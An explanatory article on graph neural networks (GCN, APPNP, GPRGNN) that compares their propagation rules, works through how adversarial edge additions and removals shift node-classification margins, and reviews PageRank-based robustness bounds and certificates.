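# How GCN, APPNP and GPRGNN withstand changes to the graph, and why their propagation rules differ in vulnerability

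## How graph neural networks pass information, and how edge attacks disturb it

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for items that have both properties and links to one another, such as papers that cite other papers or accounts that pay other accounts. Its most common task is node classification. The user supplies one large graph, in which the items are nodes and the links are edges, along with the correct classes of a few nodes, and the model predicts the classes of the rest. It mixes each node's properties with those of the nodes around it, which usually improves the predictions. But the mixing also means that an attacker can change the prediction for a node by adding or removing edges, without altering the node's own data.

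GCN (graph convolutional network), APPNP (approximate personalized propagation of neural predictions) and GPRGNN (generalized PageRank graph neural network) are models of this kind. Their computations are closely related and differ mainly in how they weight information by the number of steps it has travelled. Researchers have offered several competing explanations of why such differences should make one model easier to attack than another, all of which depend on the formulas below.

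Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced GCN and tested it on Cora, a citation graph that the field still uses. Cora has 2,708 nodes, which are scientific papers, and 5,429 edges, which are citations that the model treats as undirected. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains, and one of seven class labels. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labels per class, 140 in all, but gave the model the features of every paper. A node's degree is its number of edges, which averages about four in Cora.

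Edges help here because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily. *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network* (Chien, Peng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPRGNN, measures homophily as the fraction of each node's neighbours that share its label, averaged over all nodes. Cora scores 0.825, while Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages, scores 0.217, and Texas, a small graph of web pages, scores 0.057. Graphs with low scores are called heterophilic.

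Edges can be useful even when the score is low, because neighbours can differ in a regular way that a model can learn. In tests by Chien and colleagues, a plain neural network that ignores the edges classified 31.3% of Squirrel's nodes correctly, while GCN classified 45.7%. On Texas, the plain network did better, with 92.3% against GCN's 75.2%. They conjecture that Squirrel's edges are informative and Texas's are not, a difference that the index does not capture.

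### Three rules for mixing

All three models use the same propagation matrix, S. To build it, start from the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Add a 1 at each diagonal position, so that every node has a link to itself (a self-loop). Then divide the entry for i and j by √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)), where d_i and d_j are the two degrees. As Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, write it out, one multiplication by S replaces the value h_i at node i with

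h_i / (d_i + 1) + the sum over neighbours j of h_j / √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)).

If a paper has two neighbours, one of degree 1 and one of degree 7, its own value gets weight 1/3, the first neighbour's gets 1/√6 (about 0.41), and the second's gets 1/√24 (about 0.20). A sparsely linked neighbour therefore counts for more than a well-connected one, and in this case more than the paper itself.

GCN applies S once in every layer. A layer multiplies the current values by S, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights W, and passes it through a non-linearity called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The usual two-layer version, with X for the matrix of features, is

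Z = softmax(S · ReLU(S X W₀) · W₁),

where softmax turns the final scores into class probabilities. Information reaches a node from at most two steps away. Wu and colleagues removed the ReLU, at which point the two multiplications by S merge and so do the two weight matrices, leaving softmax(S² X W). They reported accuracy comparable to GCN's on many tasks. Chien and colleagues found a looser match for this linear model, 70.8% against GCN's 75.2% on Cora and 55.2% against 75.2% on Texas. Arguments about GCN that treat it as S² are arguments about a simplified relative.

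Two steps is a short distance in the test graphs used in *Predict then Propagate* (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018), where the average shortest path between nodes runs from about five to nine edges. (Klicpera later published as Gasteiger, and recent papers cite the work under that name.) Stacking more GCN layers extends the reach, but each layer adds weights to train, and each multiplication by S makes the nodes' representations more alike. If one keeps multiplying by S with no ReLU in between, the differences between nodes eventually depend only on their degrees, and the information from each node's features is lost. This is called oversmoothing.

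The remedy that Klicpera and colleagues chose comes from personalized PageRank, a ranking method built on a random walker who now and then jumps back to the starting point. APPNP first computes the logits H, the per-class scores that a small neural network gives each node from its own features, with no use of the edges. Then it sets Z(0) = H and repeats

Z(k+1) = (1 − α) S Z(k) + α H

for K steps, with a softmax at the end. At every step a share α, the restart probability, goes back to the node's own logits. The usual settings are α = 0.1 and K = 10. When Klicpera and colleagues set α to zero, accuracy broke down as they added steps; with α = 0.1 it rose and then levelled off. The best values lay between about 0.05 and 0.2, depending on the graph. Since the propagation has no trainable weights, ten steps need no more parameters than one. On Cora-ML, a different extract of citation data with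 2,810 nodes, APPNP reached 85.1% against 83.4% for a carefully tuned GCN.

GPRGNN keeps the first half of this design and frees the second. It computes H in the same way and outputs

Z = softmax(γ_0 H + γ_1 S H + γ_2 S² H + … + γ_K S^K H),

with propagation coefficients γ_k that training sets together with the weights of the neural network. With K = 10 that adds eleven numbers to the model. They may be negative, and heterophilic graphs are the reason. Chien and colleagues cite dating networks, where many people link mainly to the opposite sex, and proteins, where different classes of amino acid are more likely to connect. Averaging with the neighbours pulls such nodes towards the wrong class, while a negative coefficient subtracts what the neighbours have in common. The design also gives a second escape from oversmoothing: if distant steps carry only blur, they raise the training loss, and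 training shrinks their coefficients.

As its design would suggest, GPRGNN improved on the other models on Squirrel, scoring 49.9% against 45.7% for GCN and 34.8% for APPNP. On Cora it roughly matched APPNP, 79.5% to 79.4%, and on Citeseer, another citation graph, APPNP was about one point ahead. On Texas, GPRGNN's 92.9% barely exceeded the plain network's 92.3%, so the learned coefficients did little there beyond keeping the edges from lowering accuracy.

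### One polynomial, different coefficients

The GPRGNN formula is a polynomial in S, and the other rules fit into it. Two steps of APPNP are enough to show how:

Z(1) = α H + (1 − α) S H

Z(2) = α H + α(1 − α) S H + (1 − α)² S² H.

After K steps, the coefficient of term k is α(1 − α)^k for every k below K, and the coefficient of the last term is (1 − α)^K. These coefficients always add up to 1.

| Model | γ_0, γ_1, γ_2, … | How the values are set |
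|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network, no graph | 1, 0, 0, … | fixed |
| One GCN step | 0, 1, 0, … | fixed |
| Two GCN layers without the ReLU | 0, 0, 1, 0, … | fixed |
| APPNP, α = 0.1 and K = 10 | 0.100, 0.090, 0.081, …, 0.039, 0.349 | fixed once α and K are chosen |
| GPRGNN | any values, positive or negative | learned |

In the APPNP row, the direct weight on a node's own features is only 0.1 at the usual settings, although most descriptions of the model emphasize those features. The tenth and last step has by far the largest coefficient, 0.349, because the iteration is cut off there. An infinite iteration would spread that weight over step ten and all later steps. A node's own logits get more than 0.1 in total, because self-loops and round trips return part of S H, S² H and the later terms to the node, in an amount that depends on the graph around it.

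*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses the same common form but gives a GCN step the coefficient −1. The sign makes no difference, since the network that produces H can flip it. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) breaks more than 200 architectures into seven components, and its entries for APPNP and GPRGNN likewise differ only in the coefficients on the powers of S. It puts GCN in a different family, as a local layer that one stacks, and GCN indeed fits the table above exactly only for a single step or with the ReLU removed.

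### Graph filters

We can describe a propagation rule by the frequencies it lets through, just as engineers describe an audio filter by the pitches it lets through. On a graph, a signal assigns one number to each node, such as its score for one class. The signal has low frequency if it changes little across edges and high frequency if it changes a lot.

Suppose two papers are linked only to each other, so both have degree 1 and every entry of S is 1/2. If their scores for some class are 3 and 1, the signal is the sum of a shared part (2, 2) and a difference part (1, −1). A GCN step turns (3, 1) into (2, 2). It acts as a low-pass filter because it keeps the shared part and removes the difference. Coefficients of 1 and −1 subtract the average from the original scores, which gives (1, −1). This is a high-pass filter because it keeps the difference and removes the shared part. APPNP with α =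 0.1 gives (2.1, 1.9), so it is still low-pass but keeps a tenth of the difference.

Larger graphs have many frequencies instead of two. Each corresponds to an eigenvector of S, a pattern over the nodes that multiplication by S merely rescales by a number λ, its eigenvalue. The smoothest pattern has λ = 1, and λ falls as the pattern changes more sharply across edges. A model with coefficients γ_k multiplies each pattern by

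g(λ) = γ_0 + γ_1 λ + γ_2 λ² + … + γ_K λ^K,

and this function g is the graph filter. Self-loops matter here. Without them λ can go down to −1, and a pattern at −1 only changes sign at each step without fading. Wu and colleagues computed that on Cora the self-loops raise the lowest value to about −0.5, so that repeated multiplication by S does wear the sharp patterns away.

Chien and colleagues proved that on a connected graph the filter is low-pass whenever the coefficients are non-negative, add up to 1, and put some weight beyond step zero. This is because every λ other than 1 is smaller than 1 in size, so each further power shrinks the corresponding patterns and leaves the smoothest one unchanged. APPNP meets the conditions for any α below 1, and so does the linear version of GCN. Coefficients that alternate in sign and shrink, such as 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, give a high-pass filter if there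 are enough of them. GPRGNN can learn either kind of filter. On the homophilic graphs PubMed and Photo it learned only positive coefficients, while on Squirrel the coefficients switched between positive and negative.

Low-pass filters suit homophilic graphs because they make linked nodes more alike, and linked nodes there usually share a class. On heterophilic graphs, they blur the differences between classes. This account has changed little. *Learning from Heterophilic Graphs* (2025) explains it in almost the same terms, and *Convex--Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still describes GCN and several of its relatives as low-pass. But it is a rule of thumb, since GCN and APPNP are both low-pass by this standard and scored eleven points apart on Squirrel.

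### The attacker's problem

In 2018, nobody had yet studied whether deliberate manipulation breaks such models. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, reasoned that a prediction might be steadier if it draws on many nodes instead of one, but also that a change in one place could cascade to others. In their experiments, a few changes were enough to cut accuracy on the targeted nodes sharply. Their practical examples included spammers who plant false information in social networks and a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for another. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, also describes fraud detection and security as areas where models face real opponents who adapt.

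An edge attack flips entries of the adjacency matrix, turning a 0 into a 1 (a new edge) or a 1 into a 0 (a deleted one). Gosch and colleagues write the perturbed matrix as

Ã = A + (1 − 2A) ⊙ P,

where P has a 1 wherever the attacker makes a change, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If A has a 0 at some position, the bracket equals 1 and the flip adds an edge; if A has a 1, the bracket equals −1 and the flip removes it. The attacker looks for the P that causes the most misclassified nodes within a budget. Trying every combination is hopeless. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so practical attacks follow gradients to an approximate answer. Only 5,429 of those pairs are edges, which means that almost every change open to the attacker is an addition.

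The budget has two parts. The global budget limits the changes in the whole graph, and researchers usually state it as a share ε of the edges. Gosch and colleagues calculate it by adding up the degrees of the nodes under attack, halving the sum, multiplying by ε and rounding down. On Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges, an ε of 10% allows 798 changes if every node is a target and about 80 if a tenth of the nodes are. Gosch and colleagues give 798 changes for an ε of 5%, which fits only if each undirected edge is counted twice.

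If the only limit is global, an attacker can concentrate a large share of the allowed changes on one node. The average degree in Cora-ML is 5.68 and most nodes have a degree below three, so a few dozen new edges would far outnumber a typical node's real ones. A local budget prevents this by limiting the changes at each node. Gosch and colleagues set it at half the node's degree, rounded down, on most of their graphs, and each changed edge counts against the budgets of both its endpoints. A node with one edge therefore has a local budget of zero, and a node with two or three edges has a budget of one, so most of Cora-ML's nodes can undergo at most one change.

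*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) also defines both budgets for directed graphs and lets the analyst mark some edges as fixed and others as "fragile", meaning open to change. Its α is the probability that the random walker follows an edge, which is 1 minus the restart probability used here.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) calls an attack local if it targets the prediction for one node, and global if it targets a large fraction of the nodes with one shared budget. A single change can be enough for a local attack. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks, each limited to one change per target, on nodes that GCN had classified correctly. The strongest flipped 32% of the targets on Cora and 35% on Citeseer, and even a crude method that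 uses no gradients flipped 13% and 15%. Some targets were chosen because GCN had classified them correctly by only a small margin, so these are not rates for an average node. The undefended models in the benchmark were GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, so the comparison does not include APPNP or GPRGNN.

Those figures are for evasion, in which the model trains on the clean graph and the attacker changes the graph afterwards. In poisoning, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate change would produce a different trained model. Zügner and colleagues still considered it the more realistic threat for graphs like Cora, where the nodes to be classified are already present during training and the model would normally be retrained on the current graph. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, the two kinds of attack had similar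 success rates, with the best poisoning attack flipping 33% of the targets on Cora and 36% on Citeseer.

For comparing propagation rules, the distinction matters more than those similar numbers suggest. Collect the whole polynomial into one matrix, T = γ_0 I + γ_1 S + … + γ_K S^K, where I is the identity matrix, so that T_vu is the weight that node v gives to the logits of node u. The margin of v, its score for the correct class minus its score for the strongest wrong one, is then a weighted sum:

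margin of v = the sum over all nodes u of T_vu × (u's logit for the correct class − u's logit for the wrong class).

Bojchevski and Günnemann build their guarantees on this fact, using a close variant of APPNP. When the margin drops below zero, the model misclassifies the node. An evasion attack on APPNP or GPRGNN cannot change the logits, which depend only on features and trained weights, or the coefficients γ_k, which are fixed after training. The attacker can only alter S so that T gives less weight to nodes that support the correct class and more to nodes that support a wrong one. In GCN, the effect of the graph cannot be separated from the rest of the model in this way unless the ReLU is removed, because an edge change also alters the hidden values between layers. Under poisoning, the separation fails for APPNP and GPRGNN too, because retraining on the altered graph changes the logits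 and, in GPRGNN, the coefficients.

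## What one added or removed edge does under each rule

We can work out by hand how much damage one edge does in a graph of four nodes. The target t has two neighbours, a and b, which are not connected to each other. The logits of t, a and b each favour t's correct class by a margin of 1. The fourth node, x, has no edges, and its margin is −3, so it strongly favours a wrong class. After training, the attacker adds an edge between t and x.

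S is row-normalised here to keep the fractions simple, so each node takes the plain average of itself and its neighbours. GCN, APPNP and GPRGNN use the symmetric form, which divides by the square roots of both nodes' degrees, and the table below also gives the results for that form. Bojchevski and Günnemann replaced the symmetric matrix with a row-normalised one in their variant of APPNP to make the analysis tractable, and found that it predicted about as well.

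### Adding an edge

Before the attack, t averages only nodes with margin 1, so its margin is 1 under every rule whose coefficients add up to 1. Afterwards it gives some weight w to x and the remaining 1 − w to nodes with margin 1:

new margin of t = (1 − w) × 1 + w × (−3) = 1 − 4w.

With one step of S, t averages four nodes, so w = 1/4 and the margin is exactly 0.

With S², the signal from x can reach t by two routes. It can stay at x for one step (weight 1/2, because x now averages itself and t) and then cross to t (weight 1/4), or it can cross first and then stay at t (1/4 both times). Adding the routes gives

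w = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 = 0.1875,

and a margin of 0.25.

For APPNP, write p_v for the weight that node v gives to x once the iteration has converged. At that point another step changes nothing, so each p_v equals (1 − α) times the average of p over v and its neighbours, plus α if v is x itself. Since a and b are in the same position, three equations are enough:

p_a = (1 − α)(p_a + p_t)/2

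p_x = (1 − α)(p_x + p_t)/2 + α

p_t = (1 − α)(p_t + 2p_a + p_x)/4

Solving the first two for p_a and p_x and substituting them into the third gives p_t = (1 − α)/(5 − α). At α = 0.1 this is 0.9/4.9, or 0.184, and the margin is 0.265. Stopping after the usual ten steps gives almost the same result.

With illustrative GPRGNN coefficients of (0.5, 0, 0.5), half the weight stays on t's own logits and half goes through S², so w is half of 0.1875, or 0.09375.

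| Rule | Weight t gives x | New margin of t | New margin with symmetric S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of S | 0.250 | 0 | −0.104 |
| S² (two GCN layers without the ReLU) | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.172 |
| APPNP, α = 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.265 | 0.189 |
| APPNP, α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.510 |
| APPNP, α = 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.902 | 0.892 |
| GPRGNN, γ = (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.094 | 0.625 | 0.586 |

At its usual setting, then, APPNP hardly differs from a two-step GCN. The restart makes little difference because S² also returns considerable weight to t through self-loops and round trips. The total weight on t's own logits is 0.4375 under S² and 0.449 under APPNP with α = 0.1. Only a much larger α makes a substantial difference, and a general bound on the damage tightens as α grows.

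The illustrative GPRGNN and APPNP with α = 0.5 both put a coefficient of 0.5 on t's own logits. GPRGNN does slightly better because it uses only even steps, while APPNP also puts 0.25 on the one-step term, where x has the most weight. Other coefficients can reverse x's effect. With γ = (1.5, −0.5), x gets a weight of −0.125 and t's margin rises to 1.5. But an attacker who knew these coefficients would instead attach a node that strongly favours the correct class.

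The symmetric form keeps the rules in the same order but makes every result a little worse for t. One step of S now misclassifies t because the weight on x rises from 0.25 to 1/√8, about 0.354.

A longer reach can also be a disadvantage. Suppose the attacker cannot change t directly and links x to a instead. One step of S leaves t's margin at 1, since x is two steps away. S² lowers it to 0.556, and APPNP with α = 0.1 lowers it to 0.439. Such indirect attacks work, but less well than direct ones. When Zügner and colleagues attacked through five of each target's neighbours on Cora, changing both features and edges, GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly, compared with 90% on the clean graph and 1% under the direct attack.

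### Removing edges

Now suppose t's own margin is −1 and both of its neighbours have a margin of +2. One step of S gives (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If the attacker removes one neighbour, the average falls to 0.5. If the attacker removes both, it falls to −1 and the model misclassifies t. The attacker then has no more of t's edges to remove. A node without edges averages only itself, so under every rule in the table it keeps the margin that its own features give it.

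*Graph Universal Adversarial Defense*, the 2022 paper that introduced the defence *GUARD*, gives as one reason to concentrate on added edges that GCN at worst becomes a plain neural network if an attacker removes all of a node's edges. This is true of complete removal, but partial removal can do more harm. If t has a margin of +1 and its neighbours have +2 and −2, the average is 0.33. Deleting the +2 neighbour lowers it to −0.5, while deleting both raises it to 1. Still, deletion can only remove t's support and leave it with negative-margin neighbours it already had, whereas insertion can connect t to the node with the most negative margin in the whole graph.

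In practice, inserting one edge changes a GCN's predictions for far more nodes than deleting one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a two-layer GCN and tried every possible single-edge change at every node. One insertion was enough to change the prediction for 79.57% of the nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer, while one deletion was enough for only 14.26% and 13.77%. Allowing either kind of change flipped no more nodes than insertion alone, so every node that withstood insertion also withstood deletion. The insertion rates are far above the 32% and 35% that the strongest one-change attack reached in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. Part of the gap is probably because an exhaustive search cannot miss the best edge, but the targets and trained models also differed.

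Adding edges gives an attacker more power than removing them, partly because almost every possible change is an addition. Bojchevski and Günnemann could also certify significantly more nodes as safe when the attacker could only remove edges. Their setting somewhat favours that result, because they protected enough edges to keep the whole graph connected, so no deletion could isolate a node.

Attack algorithms, too, mostly add edges. Nettack, the method of Zügner and colleagues, repeatedly picks the change that most reduces the target's margin in the S² model. *Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020) reports that 83% to 91% of Nettack's edge changes on three citation graphs were additions, and at least 98.5% of those linked nodes of different classes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a poisoning attack on the whole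 graph. About 81% of its changes on Cora-ML were additions, and most of these also linked nodes of different classes.

These shares are weaker evidence than they seem, because an attacker who flipped pairs of nodes at random would almost never delete an edge. Metattack's 19% of deletions is surprisingly high by comparison, which suggests that a well-chosen deletion can be quite effective. The share rises when the attacker can change more edges. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, counted 226 additions and 27 deletions when Metattack could change 5% of Cora's edges, and 981 additions and 287 deletions when it could change 25%. On Polblogs, a much denser graph of political blogs, deletions rose from 12% of the changes to 40%.

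### Why degree matters

The one-step average also explains why nodes with few edges are the easiest to flip. Give t and its d neighbours a margin of m each, and attach a node with margin −c. The new average is

((d + 1)m − c) / (d + 2),

which is negative once c exceeds (d + 1)m. With one neighbour, the newcomer must be more than twice as hostile as each supporter is friendly. With two neighbours it must be more than three times as hostile, which is why the example ended at exactly zero, and with twelve neighbours, more than thirteen times.

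Zügner and colleagues found that well-connected nodes were harder to misclassify, as expected, but their design hides much of the effect because it allowed as many changes as the target's degree plus two, so well-connected targets faced larger attacks. Accuracy still fell from 87.8% to 0.3% for targets with one to five edges, and from 100% to 5% for those with more than 100. A high degree doesn't guarantee protection, however. Chen and colleagues describe a node in Cora that a single added edge flipped, even though it had degree 12 and its whole two-step neighbourhood shared its class. Margins in a trained GCN are evidently uneven enough for one outlying neighbour to outweigh a dozen from the node's own class.

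Adding an edge also reduces the weights of the existing ones. In the first example, t's weights on itself, a and b each fall from 1/3 to 1/4. Even if x had a margin of 0, this dilution would lower t's margin from 1 to 0.75. Dilution therefore accounts for a quarter of the damage in the one-step case, and x's negative margin accounts for the rest. Deleting an edge raises the remaining weights. When t loses one of its two neighbours, its weights on itself and on the other neighbour each rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

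With symmetric S, the reweighting spreads further. The weight that a gives t falls from 1/√6 to 1/√8, although the attacker has not changed a's edges. Nettack's search accounts for this by updating the entries of S² with the new degrees for every candidate edge.

The degree of the attached node also matters, because the symmetric form gives more weight to neighbours with few edges. After the attack, t's weight on x is 1/√((d_t + 2)(d_x + 2)), where d_t and d_x are the degrees before the attack. If x had only one edge before the attack, it therefore gets twice the weight of a genuine neighbour of degree 11, since √(12/3) = 2. In the row-normalised form, the two would get equal weight in a single step.

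Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021), in *Structack*, derived the same dependence on both degrees for a GCN without the ReLU, then tested it on the ordinary non-linear model. In five datasets, they added 5% more edges between random nodes from chosen degree groups and trained GCN on the altered graphs. Edges between low-degree nodes did the most harm, even though the procedure used no labels or features.

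It is less clear how strongly attacks favour low-degree nodes when the choice of nodes is unrestricted. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, report that their attacks linked targets to nodes with an average degree of 1.15 to 1.94, in graphs with average degrees of 3.48 to 4.50. But their methods shortlist candidates with a score that penalises high degree, so the preference is partly built in. *DeepInsight* (2021) also found this preference in Nettack, except on the dense Polblogs graph, where suitable low-degree nodes are scarce. Zügner and Günnemann found only a slight tendency towards low-degree nodes in Metattack.

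*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attacked edges generally scored higher than original ones on ten structural measures, including degree. The difference was clearest for several kinds of centrality, such as how many shortest paths run through an edge. An edge can score high on that measure even if its endpoints have low degree, because a new link between distant parts of a graph becomes a shortcut.

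### What the example leaves out

The arithmetic leaves out GCN's ReLU, which may switch some hidden values on or off when an edge changes. This omission seems to matter little for finding harmful edges, since Nettack's changes are chosen using the linear S² model and still defeat the non-linear GCN almost completely. However, the exact margins in the table would be different with ReLU included.

Retraining is a more serious omission. Zügner and Günnemann let Metattack change 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. A GCN trained on the clean graph dropped only from 85% to 83% accuracy when tested on the altered graph. A GCN trained on the altered graph reached 40% there and only 52% on the clean graph. Metattack does its damage mainly by corrupting the weights, so its preference for inserting edges only indirectly supports an explanation based on averaging fixed logits.

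Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, split the estimated effect of editing a single edge into two parts. One part measures how the edit changes the flow of information while the weights stay fixed, and the other measures how it shifts the weights. On Cora the two parts were similar in size but only weakly correlated, so an edge that does little harm in evasion may still do harm in poisoning. They tested GCN and two other architectures, but not APPNP or GPRGNN.

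The effects of several edges are not additive. If the attacker links t to a second node like x, the one-step margin goes from 0 to (3 − 6)/5 = −0.6, a smaller drop than the first edge caused. Fang and colleagues show a similar pattern for one node in Cora, where the best single edge lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.32, the best pair by 0.45 and the best three by 0.47. Some of that flattening is inevitable because a probability cannot fall below zero. The best pair contained the best single edge, and the best three contained the best pair, so choosing one edge at a time worked well for this node. Across 1,000 targets, however, a search that kept several candidate combinations flipped 96.8% of GCN's predictions on Cora, against 93.6% for the one-at-a-time version.

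## The view that APPNP's restart to a node's own features protects it

One might expect APPNP's restart to make the model harder to attack, because an attacker who changes edges after training cannot change a node's own logits. Two theoretical results support this expectation. The first is a bound on how much an edge change can alter the weights that a given node uses. The second is an algorithm for a model closely related to APPNP, which finds the worst graph an attacker could produce and so determines whether a prediction can change.

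### How far a change can travel

Picture a random walker who starts at node t. At each step the walker jumps back to t with probability α, and otherwise follows one of the current node's links at random. The random-walk matrix P holds the chances for a single move. If node v has four links, row v of P has 1/4 in four places and 0 elsewhere. The personalised PageRank matrix Π holds the long-run result: Π_tv is the share of time that the walker from t spends at v. As a formula,

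Π = α (I − (1 − α) P)⁻¹.

If APPNP used P in place of S and ran forever, Π_tv would be exactly the weight that t gives to v's logits.

Suppose an attacker changes some edges, which turns P into P′ and Π into Π′. For any two invertible matrices, Π′ − Π = Π (Π⁻¹ − Π′⁻¹) Π′. Here the inverses are simple, since Π⁻¹ = (I − (1 − α) P)/α, and substituting them gives

Π′ − Π = ((1 − α)/α) Π (P′ − P) Π′.

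The matrix P′ − P is zero except in the rows of nodes whose links changed. In each of those rows the absolute values add up to at most 2, a figure they reach when a node loses all its links and gets entirely new ones. Multiplying by Π′ cannot increase that total, because every row of Π′ consists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Row t of the identity therefore gives

total change in t's weights ≤ (2(1 − α)/α) × t's PageRank on the altered nodes.

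At α = 0.1 the factor in front is 18. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, so a node with an average share of t's PageRank holds 1/2,810 of it. However many of that node's links an attacker rewires, t's weights can change by at most 18/2,810, or about 0.006, in total. Some nodes gain the weight that others lose, so t's margin moves by at most half of this amount times the gap between the highest and lowest margins in the graph. Most single nodes in a large graph can hardly affect t.

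In 2001, *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability*, by Ng, Zheng and Jordan, proved almost the same bound for ordinary PageRank, in which the surfer resets to a random web page. The proof follows two surfers, one on the old web and one on the altered web. They start on the same page, always reset together to the same page, and choose the same links until they reach an altered page. Let d be the long-run chance that they are on different pages, and s the PageRank of the altered pages. The surfers can be apart after a step only if they did not reset and were either apart already or on an altered page. So d is at most (1 − α)(d + s), which rearranges to d ≤ (1 − α)s/α, and the total change in PageRank is at most twice d. The published theorem drops the factor 1 − α and states the bound as 2s/α. The same argument works if both surfers always return to t.

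Nielsen's *How changing the structure of the web changes PageRank* starts from the related fact that one PageRank step shrinks the distance between any two distributions to at most 1 − α times what it was. The effect of a detour therefore fades faster when the restart probability α is larger. In a companion paper, *Stable Algorithms for Link Analysis*, Ng, Zheng and Jordan make the same point in terms of walk length. A walk lasts 1/α steps on average before it restarts, and a longer walk is more likely to reach an altered page, so they expected PageRank to be more sensitive when the restart probability is small.

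They also ranked the machine-learning papers in the Cora citation database, then repeated the ranking five times, each time with a random 30% of the papers deleted. PageRank's top eight papers stayed in the top nine every time. Under HITS, a ranking method without resets, the paper in fifth place fell as low as 171st. But random deletion is a much milder test than an attack in which an opponent chooses which edges to change.

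### Finding the worst graph exactly

The bound covers every possible attack of a given reach, so it is often far too pessimistic. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead computed the actual worst case. Their model, π-PPNP, is APPNP with row-normalised weights and infinitely many steps, so its weights are exactly the entries of Π. As before, t's margin is a weighted sum of all the nodes' own margins. Certifying t requires the smallest value of this sum over all graphs that the attacker can produce, and there are far too many graphs to try one by one.

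The random walker offers a way around this. Let the walker collect a reward at each node visited, equal to minus that node's margin, so that hostile nodes pay well. The attacker wants the walker to collect as much as possible, and controls which outgoing links each node offers. This is a Markov decision process, a standard type of problem in which someone chooses an action in each state to maximise a long-run reward. If there are only local budgets, a classic method called policy iteration solves it exactly:

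1. Start from any permitted graph.
2. For each node v, compute V_v, the total reward that a walker at v can expect before the next restart. This takes one system of linear equations, V = r + (1 − α) P V, where r holds the rewards.
3. At each node i, compare every possible destination j with the average of V over i's current links. Adding a link to j helps the attacker if V_j is above that average, and removing a link to j helps if V_j is below it.
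4. At each node, choose the most profitable changes that the local budget allows, then return to step 2. Stop when the choices no longer change.

In the four-node graph again, with α = 0.1, the attacker may now add one outgoing link at t. Before the attack, V is −10 at t, a and b, and +30 at the hostile node x, because a walk lasts ten steps on average and each step adds −1 or +3. A link from t to x therefore beats the average of t's current links by 40, while removing the link to a or b gains nothing. Adding the link to x raises V_t to 12.1. A second round picks the same link, so the algorithm stops. The worst-case margin of t is −α V_t = −1.21, which is negative, so the attack succeeds.

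Choosing greedily at each node works because the best links at a node do not depend on where the walk began, which also means that one run covers every target node. The algorithm needs one run for each ordered pair of classes, or 42 for the seven classes of Cora-ML, to find every node's worst margin. If that margin is positive, no permitted attack can change the node's prediction, and if it is negative, the algorithm has found an attack that does.

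This method depends on the restart. Because the chance of a restart is the same at every step, the attacker's best links at a node are the same on every visit by the walker, and a single graph can be optimal throughout. With the coefficients of S², or those that GPRGNN learns, the best links may differ from one step to the next, but a real attacker has to choose one graph. Letting the links vary by step would still give a valid lower bound on the margin, but not its exact value. GCN and GPRGNN therefore have no certificate of this type as exact as π-PPNP's.

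The exact method also fails under a global budget, because all nodes then share one allowance of changes and the attacker can no longer decide at each node separately. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that the problem becomes NP-hard. It includes, as a special case, the older problem of choosing a fixed number of new links to raise a web page's PageRank as much as possible. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum for that older problem.

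They therefore settle for a lower bound on the margin. They add an auxiliary node for every edge open to change. Setting this node to "on" sends the walker across the edge, and setting it to "off" sends the walker back and cancels the reward for the detour. This replaces an exponential number of choices at each node with one yes-or-no choice per edge. The resulting problem is a linear program except for the quadratic constraints that count changed edges across the whole graph. A standard relaxation replaces these with a single linear constraint. The relaxation requires an upper limit on how often the walker can visit each node, which policy iteration supplies. If the relaxed program gives a positive margin, the node is safe, but a negative margin is inconclusive because the relaxation may have allowed the attacker to change fractions of edges.

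### What the certificate found

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested π-PPNP on a version of Cora-ML with 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges, and on Citeseer, with 3,312 nodes and 4,715 edges. They trained with 20 labels per class and used a restart probability of 0.15. They counted a node as robust if no permitted attack could change the model's prediction for it, whether or not that prediction was correct.

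π-PPNP withstood removals far better than a mix of additions and removals, with a spanning tree of protected edges keeping the graph connected. It also had a larger share of robust nodes than two simpler methods, label propagation and feature propagation. Label propagation spreads the known labels over the graph and uses no features, so its lower robustness is unsurprising. Feature propagation spreads the features with the same kind of matrix Π and then applies a linear classifier. It predicted about as well as π-PPNP but was less robust. Since feature propagation and π-PPNP both have a restart, the difference must come from the logits that the restart returns to.

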